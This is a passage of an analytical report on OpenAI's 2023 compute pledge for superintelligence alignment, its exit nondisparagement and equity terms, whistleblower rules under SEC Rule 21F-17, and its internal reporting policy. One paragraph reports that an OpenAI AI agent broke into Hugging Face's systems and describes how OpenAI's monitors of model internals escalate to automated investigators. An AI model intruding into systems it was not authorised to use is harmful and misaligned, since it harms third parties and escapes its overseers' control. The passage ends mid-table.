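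The broader purpose makes the pledge much easier to meet because the amount of computing power is fixed. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity for one year equals about 2 percent of its 2025 capacity for one year. If the company owed that fifth for all four years, the total would be about 8 percent of its 2025 capacity for a year. With all of its safety work counted, OpenAI could probably reach the lower figure, and perhaps the higher one, without changing its plans. Kwon may therefore have been telling the truth, but the pledge as he described it required very little of the company.

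### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI does not seem to have published the share of its compute that it spends on safety, or on superintelligence alignment, for any year since it made the pledge. Friar gave the company's total capacity for three years but did not say how OpenAI divided it. In a post about its grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, OpenAI wrote that companies like itself were uniquely positioned to do alignment research that needs "significant compute".

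OpenAI came closest to giving a figure in August 2026, after one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new system for monitoring OpenAI's most capable models during training and testing. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) that it monitors.

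This 20 percent is a share of the computing used for the monitored work alone and is unrelated to the pledge. OpenAI did not say how much of its computing the monitored work uses. If it used a tenth, for instance, the monitoring would add about 2 percent of the company's total.

Kwon's description of the pledge would probably cover this monitoring, since it is a safety effort, but the original wording fits it less well. In the same post, OpenAI listed monitoring and alignment as separate safeguards, with monitoring meant to detect bad behaviour and alignment meant to make it less likely. It said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gave no figure.

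Some evidence about OpenAI's safety work also came out at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of the company's founders, against OpenAI and Altman. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified about the closing of safety teams (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve its AGI Readiness team. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. She thought OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without that kind of work.

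Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed large amounts of compute to develop commercial products, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony adds to the evidence that safety teams had trouble surviving at OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence about the pledge, because a company can close a team and have other people continue its research, as OpenAI said it was doing with Superalignment.

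### What would show whether OpenAI kept the pledge

The four years end on 5 July 2027, so in December 2026 OpenAI still has about seven months. In principle the test is simple. If B is the compute that OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, and A is the compute it uses for superintelligence alignment over the four years, OpenAI will have kept the pledge if A is at least 0.2 × B. To apply the test, outsiders would need four things from the company:

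1. The size of B, including the chips on order, and whether it stands for one year of those chips' work or four.
2. The compute used for superintelligence alignment in each year since July 2023, reported separately from other safety work.
3. The rule for counting work with more than one purpose. Training a model on human feedback, for example, can make it both safer and a better product.
4. The compute that OpenAI still plans to provide before the deadline.

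Someone outside the company would also have to check these figures, because the result depends so much on what OpenAI chooses to count. A record of the compute requests that managers refused would help too because, unlike a total, it would show whether alignment researchers had as much compute as they could use.

If OpenAI objects that competitors could learn from such numbers, it could avoid most of this problem by setting B at 100 and reporting everything else in proportion. This would show how much went to alignment without revealing how many chips the company had. The case for secrecy is also weaker than it was in 2024, because Friar has since published the company's total capacity for 2023.

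## Nondisparagement agreements and employees' equity

In their next two questions, the senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements, and to give up any other power it could use to penalise critics, such as excluding them from tender offers. Kwon agreed not to enforce the agreements, with one exception. He did not address tender offers, although OpenAI had told staff in June that it was relaxing its tender offer rules.

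### How the exit terms worked

According to Business Insider, OpenAI employees received a base salary of $300,000 and around $500,000 a year in "profit participation units", a form of equity. On those figures, equity made up more than 60 percent of their pay.

On 22 May 2024, five days after her first report on the exit contract, Piper published the documents behind it in Vox. They included a letter and a contract, the "General Release", that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned. The procedure had five steps:

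1. OpenAI confirmed the resignation by letter. It told the person that they had to sign "a release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep their vested units, and that this followed from the agreements under which it had granted the units.
2. It sent the release itself, which became void if the person did not sign within seven days.
3. In return for signing, the person kept the vested units and got nothing else.
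4. The person gave up almost all legal claims against OpenAI. They also promised not to disparage the company, to protect its confidential information, and to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever".
5. If the person broke one of these promises, OpenAI could demand the units back, along with damages and its legal costs.

Anyone who refused to sign the agreement could lose their equity units immediately, and even those who signed could still lose them years later for criticising the company.

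A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, and an employee who accepted equity on joining OpenAI could reasonably have expected to sign nothing more on leaving. Companies that want a departing employee to promise more usually offer something new in exchange, such as severance pay, but OpenAI offered only what the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

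The nondisparagement clause barred signers from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone outside the company in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. Because a disparaging remark can be true, the clause covered more than the false statements involved in defamation and libel. It had no end date. It made exceptions for legal duties and for rights that people cannot sign away, though whistleblowers later disputed whether the company's agreements left staff free to go to regulators.

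The secrecy clause allowed a former employee to show the terms only to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If any of these people disclosed the terms, the former employee was liable. Former employees therefore could not warn colleagues who had not yet resigned.

The short deadline added to the pressure. When one employee asked in the spring of 2024 for another week to review the documents, an OpenAI representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Yet the equity depended on the 60-day limit, so a person who let the form lapse might still have had weeks to sign a new one, if OpenAI was willing to send it.

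Piper reported that most people signed. After one refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI sent him different papers. It no longer threatened to cancel his units, but told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) found the same wording in an exit agreement, along with a condition that sellers comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

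The threat of being excluded from tender offers was almost as serious for employees as the earlier threat of losing their vested equity. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, and the company was too expensive for most buyers to acquire, so tender offers were the only realistic way for employees to get cash for their units. The new threat had an advantage for OpenAI, which could exclude someone from every sale and still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

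### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. TIME put the equity he risked by refusing to sign at about $2 million. Even after refusing, he still had confidentiality obligations, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI and discuss public facts but could not reveal its secrets.

He probably lost nothing, since OpenAI said it had never taken away vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". But he had no such assurance when he refused to sign in April. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked the money and the company backed down in response to media coverage, while the law offered him little protection.

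The timing supports the view that Piper's reporting prompted the change. Altman promised not to take back vested equity the day after her first report, and OpenAI wrote to its former employees within a week. Altman said the company had already been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month. That may be true, but OpenAI was still warning departing employees that same spring that their equity was at risk.

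OpenAI never carried out its threat to cancel equity, but that is a weak defence. Most people signed the agreement, and a company does not need to cancel anyone's equity if nearly everyone signs.

### What the executives knew

In his apology on 18 May, Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He wrote of the provision about cancelling equity, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told employees in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

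Both men's signatures were on documents that gave OpenAI this power. Kwon, as general counsel, had signed the letter that set the 60-day condition, together with Diane Yoon, the vice president of people. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company for employees' equity on 10 April 2023. Under those documents:

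- a former employee's vested units disappeared if the person did not sign a general release within 60 days;
- OpenAI could reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed;
- OpenAI had complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman knew about the clauses. His signature doesn't prove that, since chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers and he may not have read this one closely. But it set the terms on which his employees owned most of what they had earned, so not knowing would have been a serious failure, as he more or less admitted. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress they had caused but did not directly answer.

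Kwon's own position is harder to explain. In 2024 he signed a two-page letter that stated the condition in one plain sentence. Two months after his apology, he also assured the senators that employees' equity was safe.

### The notices of May and July 2024

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to tell each of its former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). This covered people like Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. The company also promised not to enforce nondisparagement terms, or terms against recruiting its staff, in anything else the former employees had signed. Several of them publicly confirmed receiving the message.

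In a statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI also said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from those they had already signed "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Altman had at first only invited worried former employees to contact him. Piper called the new approach "a huge step forward" because OpenAI was now contacting people itself and had specified what it would change.

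A former employee who relied on the message was probably safe. The release required both parties to sign any amendment, and OpenAI's message was one-sided. But a company can usually give up its own rights under a contract, and it would have great difficulty suing someone for criticism it had told them in writing they could make.

But OpenAI did not free anyone from confidentiality, and the release defined confidential information broadly enough to include "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies" as well as trade secrets and computer programs. A former employee could now say that OpenAI was careless about safety, but the company could still claim a breach if that person revealed how many people worked on a safety test or how long managers gave them for it. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its models and methods, but a definition this broad also covers many of the facts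 that would make a criticism convincing.

According to Kwon, a second message followed in July. OpenAI does not seem to have published either message, or the updated contracts that Grassley, as well as Warren and Trahan (2024), had requested. Outsiders therefore have to take the company's word that its standard exit papers no longer restrict criticism, although a former employee would have good reason to leak the papers if they still did.

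### The exception for mutual agreements

Warren and Trahan, summarizing Kwon's answer a week later, wrote that OpenAI had voided the provisions for all current and former employees. They did not mention his exception for mutual agreements, which NDTV reported.

A nondisparagement agreement is mutual if the company also promises not to disparage the employee. The standard release's opening lines referred to "mutual covenants and promises", a stock legal phrase, but only the employee promised not to disparage anyone. The exception for mutual agreements should therefore not apply to ordinary leavers who signed the standard release.

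The exception probably applies mostly to people who negotiated their own terms, such as senior executives or employees who settled a dispute. OpenAI has not said how many people it covers. Bloomberg reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, so nearly half could have remained under an obligation. Even a small number could matter, because people with enough influence to negotiate likely include some who knew the most about the company's decisions. If their agreements are secret, the public cannot tell who they are.

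There is a reasonable case for excepting mutual agreements. An employee who left on bad terms may value the company's silence, and OpenAI should not be able to cancel that protection on its own. But OpenAI could have offered to end each agreement if the former employee consented, or released the employee and kept its own promise not to disparage them. The senators also wanted to know whether people could warn the public about risks, and a former employee bound by a mutual agreement is no freer to do that than one who signed the standard form.

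### Who could sell their equity

The third question in the U.S. Senate letter, the one that mentioned tender offers, had a second part for OpenAI to answer if it would not give up its powers to penalise critics. The senators wanted to know why it would not, and how it made sure nobody used those powers against whistleblowers.

The answer that commentators quoted only repeats the assurance from the May and July messages that OpenAI would not cancel vested equity, whatever people had or had not signed. Kwon neither made nor refused the commitment on tender offers, and so avoided explaining a refusal.

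CNBC reported that OpenAI had held three tender offers by then: one in mid-2021, one between April and June 2023, and one between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two of the offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who had joined competitors had to sell outside the official offer, directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

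Some of this was meant to protect confidential information rather than to punish. OpenAI explained in an internal document that it had to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, including detailed financial data and unannounced deals with Microsoft, and it did not want competitors' employees to see that. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball", but that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over such sales.

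Some former employees also worried that OpenAI could take their stock for nothing. The holding company's rules let OpenAI buy back their units at any time for their "fair market value", and the employees had declared to the tax authorities that this value was zero when they received the units. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

In June 2024 OpenAI went further and told staff that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, and that people at competitors could take part on the same terms as other former employees. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that it also promised not to enforce the buy-back rule. But if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, current staff would come first.

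| OpenAI's power over a former employee's equity | What OpenAI had said by 31 July 2024 | What remained unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel vested units | It never had and never would | Little, if it kept its word |
| Force a sale at "fair market value" | It would not enforce the rule and would revise its documents | When it made the revision |
| Set a lower sales limit | Everyone would have the same limit | How much former staff could sell if there were too many sellers |
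| Keep a person out of a tender offer | It would no longer exclude people for working at a competitor | Whether it could still exclude a person for criticism or for breaking a company policy |

The senators had asked about the subject of the last row. A promise that all sellers will have the same limit does not specify who may sell. In late May, a former employee emailed the company to ask whether it would exclude anyone from a tender offer "under any circumstances". He had received no answer when CNBC reported on it in June. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price in the past, whatever they had signed. The spokesperson did not expect this to change but did not promise that it wouldn't, and OpenAI decided who was eligible.

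Kwon could have given the senators a much better answer by describing the June changes. Stein-Perlman found the omission puzzling, because OpenAI had little reason to exclude anyone and a strong reason to say that it would not. Perhaps the company's lawyers wanted to keep some discretion, for instance over a person who had leaked trade secrets. Former employees who were thinking of speaking out still had to guess whether OpenAI would exclude them.

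### What former employees have been able to do since

In OpenAI's next tender offer, at the end of 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $10 million each, provided OpenAI had issued their units more than two years earlier. Three founders of Anthropic, a direct competitor, seemed to meet the conditions, but Anthropic would not say whether they took part.

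Eligible stock was worth $2 billion, and as much as $400 million of it might go unsold. Because current staff had priority, former employees would bear any shortfall. OpenAI guaranteed them sales of only $2 million each, the same as the old limit. In the worst case, a former employee with $10 million of stock would have been no better off than under the old rules. But these terms applied to all former employees, whether or not they had criticised the company.

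No former employee seems to have said publicly that OpenAI excluded them from an equity sale for speaking out. This is fairly good evidence that such exclusions have not happened often. Former staff had already leaked hundreds of pages of documents about their equity, and reporters were watching the sales closely, so the exclusion of a well-known critic would probably have become public. Someone could still have been excluded and chosen not to complain.

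CNBC noted that the June changes did not cover donation rounds, in which staff could give vested equity to charity and reduce their taxes. OpenAI had planned to offer these only to current employees. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reports that the company opened a round to both current and former employees in November 2025. The round came after a delay of about 18 months that frustrated many staff, according to the article.

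Former employees have also criticised OpenAI openly. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months. His case is weak evidence about people who signed the release, since he never did. The cases of two people who spoke out in 2026 are more useful, because both still had OpenAI equity to lose.

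Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. Within a day he wrote on X that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. Under the old release, this might well have counted as a disparaging statement calculated to harm the company. Ho told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in shares, which he could not legally sell until OpenAI went public and a further waiting period passed. He did not suggest that this restriction was related to his views.

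The other is Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI and still owned equity in it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His warning was about the whole industry, so it is a less direct test of OpenAI's tolerance than Ho's.

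Coxon also pointed to a financial pressure that changing the exit papers cannot remove. He had left Anthropic before any of his equity there vested, so he said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. Most people who leave an AI company after several years do have something to gain. Ho said his OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he worried about what would happen to them. A former employee with OpenAI shares is free to criticise the company, but may lose money if the criticism is effective.

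A stock market listing would reduce OpenAI's power over former employees, because they could sell their shares without waiting for the company to invite them to a tender offer. But the complaints that reached Congress in 2026 were mostly about the dismissal of current employees.

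## Reporting to federal regulators

Grassley concentrated on what people could tell the government, while the nondisparagement agreements mostly affected what they could say in public. Whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using contracts that illegally discouraged staff from reporting to federal agencies, and he asked the company for records that would help show whether the accusation was true. As of December 2026, the SEC does not seem to have announced any case over the contracts.

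### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

In 2010 Congress created a programme that pays people for reporting violations of securities law, which governs how companies sell shares and other investments. If someone's original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, that person may receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise. A case that brought in $10 million could pay $1 million to $3 million, enough to make up for losing a well-paid job.

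The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 the next year to stop companies from undermining the programme. Under the rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, "No person may take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Forbidden actions include enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report. The rule makes an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff may talk to that person without asking the company's lawyers for consent.

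A company can break the rule with a contract it never enforces. In the SEC's view, presenting people with the clause is an action that impedes them. An employee who reads that she needs permission to talk to outsiders may keep quiet, in which case the company has nothing to enforce.

The SEC (2015) brought its first case of this kind against KBR, a Houston engineering company. KBR made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could be fired for discussing the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no instance in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting a violation, but KBR still paid $130,000 and amended the statement to tell employees that they could go to the SEC and other federal agencies without its approval.

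The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI. The SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 for making some former employees give up any reward for contacting the SEC. Monolith had not forbidden them to do so (Holland & Knight, 2023), but the SEC considered the waiver an impediment because it removed a financial incentive that Congress had created.

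A lawyer writing in the National Law Review has questioned whether the SEC's authority extends to any "person". The objection seems weak in OpenAI's case, because the company sold stakes to investors and paid staff partly in equity, and securities law applies to private sales as well as public ones.

Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) lists two penalties far larger than KBR's, although one of them, Activision Blizzard's, was part of a settlement that also covered accusations about how the company tracked complaints of workplace misconduct.

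| Company | Year | What the agreements required | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KBR | 2015 | Witnesses needed approval before talking to outsiders | $130,000 |
| Activision Blizzard | 2023 | Departing employees had to tell the company if a regulator contacted them | $35 million, including the other accusations |
| Monolith Resources | 2023 | Departing employees gave up rewards | $225,000 |
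| A JPMorgan Chase unit | 2024 | Clients signed confidentiality agreements that the SEC considered too restrictive | $18 million |
| Foot Locker | 2026 | Departing employees gave up rewards | $148,000 |

All the SEC's cases under the rule have ended in settlements, according to Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). No court has therefore decided whether clauses like these impede whistleblowers. OpenAI had enough money to contest the SEC's reading of the rule if it was determined to do so.

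### The letter to the SEC

Kohn wrote to Gensler, the SEC's chair, on 1 July 2024 on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers. They had recently filed a formal complaint, which remains confidential. A press release from his law firm, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged defects in OpenAI's agreements:

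1. The nondisparagement clauses made no exemption for reports of securities violations to the SEC. Someone who told the SEC that OpenAI had misled its investors might therefore be breaking a contract.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI would learn in advance who wanted to report it, and it could say no.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves allegedly contained violations of securities law. This would have made it harder to show a regulator the evidence.
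4. Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress had set aside for whistleblowers.

If the letter described the contracts accurately, OpenAI probably broke the rule as the SEC applies it. The requirement to get prior consent is similar to KBR's, and the waiver of rewards is the same as Monolith's.

The other two allegations are harder to judge. The exit release that Vox published let people show its terms only to a few advisers and close relatives, which fits the complaint about secrecy. But it made an exception for rights that people cannot sign away, and OpenAI could have argued that this covered reports to the SEC, though few employees would have known that without asking a lawyer. The exception also might not have made the waiver of rewards lawful. The SEC fined Monolith even though its agreements expressly let people take part in government investigations.

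All this relies on one side's description of the documents. Law360 could not tell whether the agreements were still in force, since the letter sometimes called them "prior NDAs". The whistleblowers seem to have thought OpenAI was already making changes. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, they asked the SEC to investigate the old agreements and to review the company's apparent efforts to comply.

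Changing the agreements early would not have undone the earlier breach. Foot Locker, a shoe retailer, began dropping its waiver of whistleblower rewards in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it. *In re Foot Locker* (2026) still treated the old agreements as a violation, although the SEC knew of nobody they had deterred.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, including those with investors. They also wanted OpenAI to tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report, to pay a fine for each improper agreement, and to correct its "culture of secrecy".

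The fine might have been the least important of these measures. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates Foot Locker's penalty at $1,000 for each of 148 agreements. At that rate, the fine for 2,000 OpenAI agreements would have been $2 million, about the value of the equity that Kokotajlo alone had put at risk. A notice to every former employee could have done more, because people who had signed the old terms might not otherwise have learned that they were free to report.

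Grassley's office said that legally protected whistleblowers had given it a copy of the letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. KKC wrote that The Washington Post, which broke the story on 13 July, first obtained the letter from a congressional source, but KKC did not name the office. Two days later Grassley's staff shared the letter with the Associated Press, Reuters and Law360. Grassley said in a statement that OpenAI's practices seemed to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers and that its nondisclosure agreements "must change".

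### What Grassley's questions could reveal

In his first question, Grassley asked OpenAI for its revised contracts. With them, his staff could have checked each of the four allegations in an afternoon by seeing whether the contracts clearly exempted reports to the government and whether they still had terms on consent, secrecy or rewards.

Even if OpenAI wrote new contracts, people who had signed the old ones remained bound by them unless the company said otherwise. When the SEC fined Monolith, it took into account that the company had written to its former employees to tell them they could still collect rewards. OpenAI also wrote to its former employees in May, but the parts of that message that became public were about equity, criticism of the company and recruiting its staff. It is unclear whether OpenAI also told them that they could report to the SEC without the company's consent and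 keep any reward.

His second question, about employees who had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, could have produced the most damaging evidence. A count of zero would have been ambiguous, but a record of a refusal could have shown OpenAI stopping someone from going to a regulator, something the SEC never found at KBR or Foot Locker. Even a request that OpenAI granted would suggest that an employee believed permission was necessary.

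Some requests would probably have been routine, however. OpenAI was working with national security agencies and talking to the government about testing its models, so staff may often have asked whether they could share technical information. That is presumably why Grassley wanted the records of each request, including which authority the employee had in mind and what the information was about. The records might have identified people who had wanted to report their employer, though OpenAI could have removed the names.

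His last question was how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since the start of 2023, and the answer was probably at least one. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). The SEC had subpoenaed the company in December 2023, a month after the board fired Altman, and was studying his internal communications.

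The SEC's investigation began long before the complaint about the contracts and concerned a different subject. It may not have been very serious. According to a summary by OODA Loop, some people familiar with it called it a predictable response to the old board's public statement about Altman, and one said the SEC had not identified any specific statement of his as misleading. In a full answer, OpenAI would have said whether the investigation existed and whether it had ended.

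The question was less likely to reveal anything about the whistleblowers' complaint, because Grassley wrote only a month after Kohn's letter to Gensler, and the SEC can look into a complaint for some time before it contacts the company.

### OpenAI's response

Bourgeois, answering Grassley for OpenAI, had pointed to its whistleblower policy and said the company had voided its nondisparagement terms and updated its documents "accordingly". This dealt directly with only one of the four allegations. If OpenAI had removed the nondisparagement clauses, it no longer mattered that they lacked an exemption for the SEC. But the company did not say whether it had also dropped the demand for prior consent, the secrecy of the agreements or the waiver of rewards. The word "accordingly" suggests the updates followed from the nondisparagement decision. They may have gone further, but the statement does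 not make that clear.

The policy is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, because a company that tells its staff they may go to any agency would have difficulty punishing someone for doing so. But it doesn't settle whether the handbook or a contract governs if the two conflict, which Warren and Trahan asked a week later.

Grassley said Congress needed to see the changes, and wrote that he wanted the records so that it could conduct "objective and independent oversight". He did not accuse OpenAI of lying about the changes. His request seems reasonable, because OpenAI could have answered the first question by sending a blank form. The form contains no trade secrets, and the old version was already on the internet.

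In 2025 Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, could still write only that the company "claims to have since rectified" its agreements. (Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, had previously worked in whistleblower law and favours stronger protections.)

### Why many safety warnings fall outside the rule

Rule 21F-17 covers reports to one agency about one kind of wrongdoing. In a case like the one Bullock and Arnold invented, of a model that can carry out cyberattacks and has weak safeguards, whether the rule applies depends on facts that have little to do with the danger:

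- If the company told investors that the model had passed a safety test it had failed, the employee can report a possible securities violation to the SEC, and the company may not impede the report.
- If the company told investors nothing false or misleading, there may be no securities violation to report, even if the model is just as dangerous.
- If the employee takes the warning to a different agency or to a newspaper, the rule does not apply, because it protects only communication with the SEC's staff.

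The rule covers "possible" violations, so the employee does not have to prove that the company broke the law. But someone worried about a dangerous model would first have to work out whether the problem also involved deceiving investors, which many engineers could not judge without a lawyer.

Employees said, for example, that OpenAI had rushed the testing of GPT-4o. The Press Herald quotes the company's reply that it "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch was stressful. Even if the employees were right, rushing a safety test is not a securities violation on its own. It might be part of one if the company gave investors a false account of the testing and the inaccuracy was important to them.

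The whistleblowers were therefore using a rule about investors for a broader purpose. Law360 noted that their letter cited a 2023 statement, signed by Altman and others, warning of a "risk of extinction" from AI. Kohn argued that people working on such a technology had to know they could take concerns to federal regulators or law enforcement. His argument is a persuasive reason to want better contracts, but the SEC could act only on the part that concerned securities law.

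A settlement could still have helped people with other concerns. KBR's new wording mentioned other federal agencies as well as the SEC, and OpenAI said its policy did too. Similar wording in OpenAI's contracts would have removed one reason to stay silent about safety. It would not have protected anyone the company fired for warning about a danger that broke no law. Grassley later tried to close that gap with a bill.

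The overlap between safety and securities law may be growing. OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork in June 2026 to sell shares to the public (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). A listed company must disclose far more to investors about its business and risks than a private one. If OpenAI stated in those disclosures that it tests every model thoroughly, an employee who knew otherwise might have a securities violation to report.

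### What the SEC has done

The SEC does not seem to have charged OpenAI with breaking Rule 21F-17 or announced a settlement with the company. Troutman describes the Foot Locker case of 22 May 2026 as the first under the rule since Paul Atkins became SEC chair, so the agency had not brought one against OpenAI under him before then.

It is not public whether the SEC ever opened an investigation into the agreements. If it did, the investigation may still be open, or the SEC may have closed it without telling anyone outside the company. A spokesperson said in July 2024 that the SEC does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. Requesting the files may not help, because the SEC refuses some requests for records of ongoing investigations.

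The SEC's long silence makes a penalty less likely but does not rule one out. Foot Locker removed the last of its waivers in June 2024, and the SEC announced its settlement with the company almost two years later. About two and a half years have passed since OpenAI told former employees in May 2024 that it was dropping the nondisparagement terms.

The SEC has also been bringing far fewer cases. *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller, 2026) reports 67 enforcement actions of all kinds in the six months to March 2026, down from 201 in the same period a year earlier. The Foot Locker case suggests that Atkins has not abandoned the rule despite the slowdown, but OpenAI could point out that it had already changed its documents.

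The outcome of the earlier investigation, into whether OpenAI misled investors, is not public either. The SEC often closes such investigations without accusing anyone, so the lack of charges does not show how much the agency examined or what it found. In May 2026, Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when the company goes public, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were concerned about Altman's personal investments, and the article does not mention the employee agreements.

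A stock market listing could make public some of the information Grassley requested. Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus that describes its significant legal proceedings. OpenAI would have to include an SEC case that threatened it with serious penalties, but might not have to include a small inquiry into old employment contracts or one that the SEC had already dropped.

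## Internal reporting channels and retaliation

Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC, and many employees with a safety concern would probably raise it inside the company first. The five senators also asked how OpenAI's staff could raise concerns (question 4) and whether the company gave them the protections it requires of its suppliers, which must ban retaliation and provide a channel for whistleblowers (question 6). Kwon could answer both questions favorably because OpenAI had a hotline and a handbook, but it is much harder to tell how well they work.

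### The hotline and the handbook

Kwon told the senators that the Integrity Line was for concerns "including about AI safety and/or violations of applicable law and policy", a statement that the letter from Senator Warren's office quotes. On paper, the hotline and the handbook's ban on retaliation gave employees both protections that OpenAI required of its suppliers.

Kwon wrote that OpenAI introduced the hotline in March 2024, but OpenAI (2026) dates it to April in a post about its whistleblowing policy. The company may have set up the hotline in March and told staff about it in April. Both dates precede Piper's reports on the exit contract, so OpenAI did not create the hotline in response to them.

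The hotline had also existed for at least five weeks when the "right to warn" signers asked AI companies for an anonymous reporting process on 4 June. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI may not have heard of it, which would explain why Warren and Trahan asked how the company had told employees about it. Or the four may have found it inadequate, since the signers wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, and OpenAI's own teams handle Integrity Line reports.

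Warren and Trahan asked for every version of the handbook since January 2022, which could have shown when OpenAI first banned retaliation. Aschenbrenner has complained that he got an official warning for his security memo to the board. Assuming his account is accurate, the warning broke OpenAI's own rule if the handbook already contained the ban, but not if the company added it later.

### The Raising Concerns Policy

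In October 2024, about two months after Warren and Trahan's deadline, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who want to report problems at AI companies. The letters from Congress may have encouraged OpenAI to publish the policy, but months of bad press could have had the same effect.

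On 12 January 2026 OpenAI announced a revised version of the policy, which is 13 pages long, up from three. AIWI had reviewed the first version with help from lawyers and scholars and sent 13 recommendations to OpenAI's leaders. On 27 January AIWI reported that the revision dealt at least partly with eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. The new version also refers to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets rules for whistleblowing at AI companies, so the law probably led to some of the changes.

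| Problem in the 2024 policy, according to AIWI | Change in the 2026 policy | What was still missing or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
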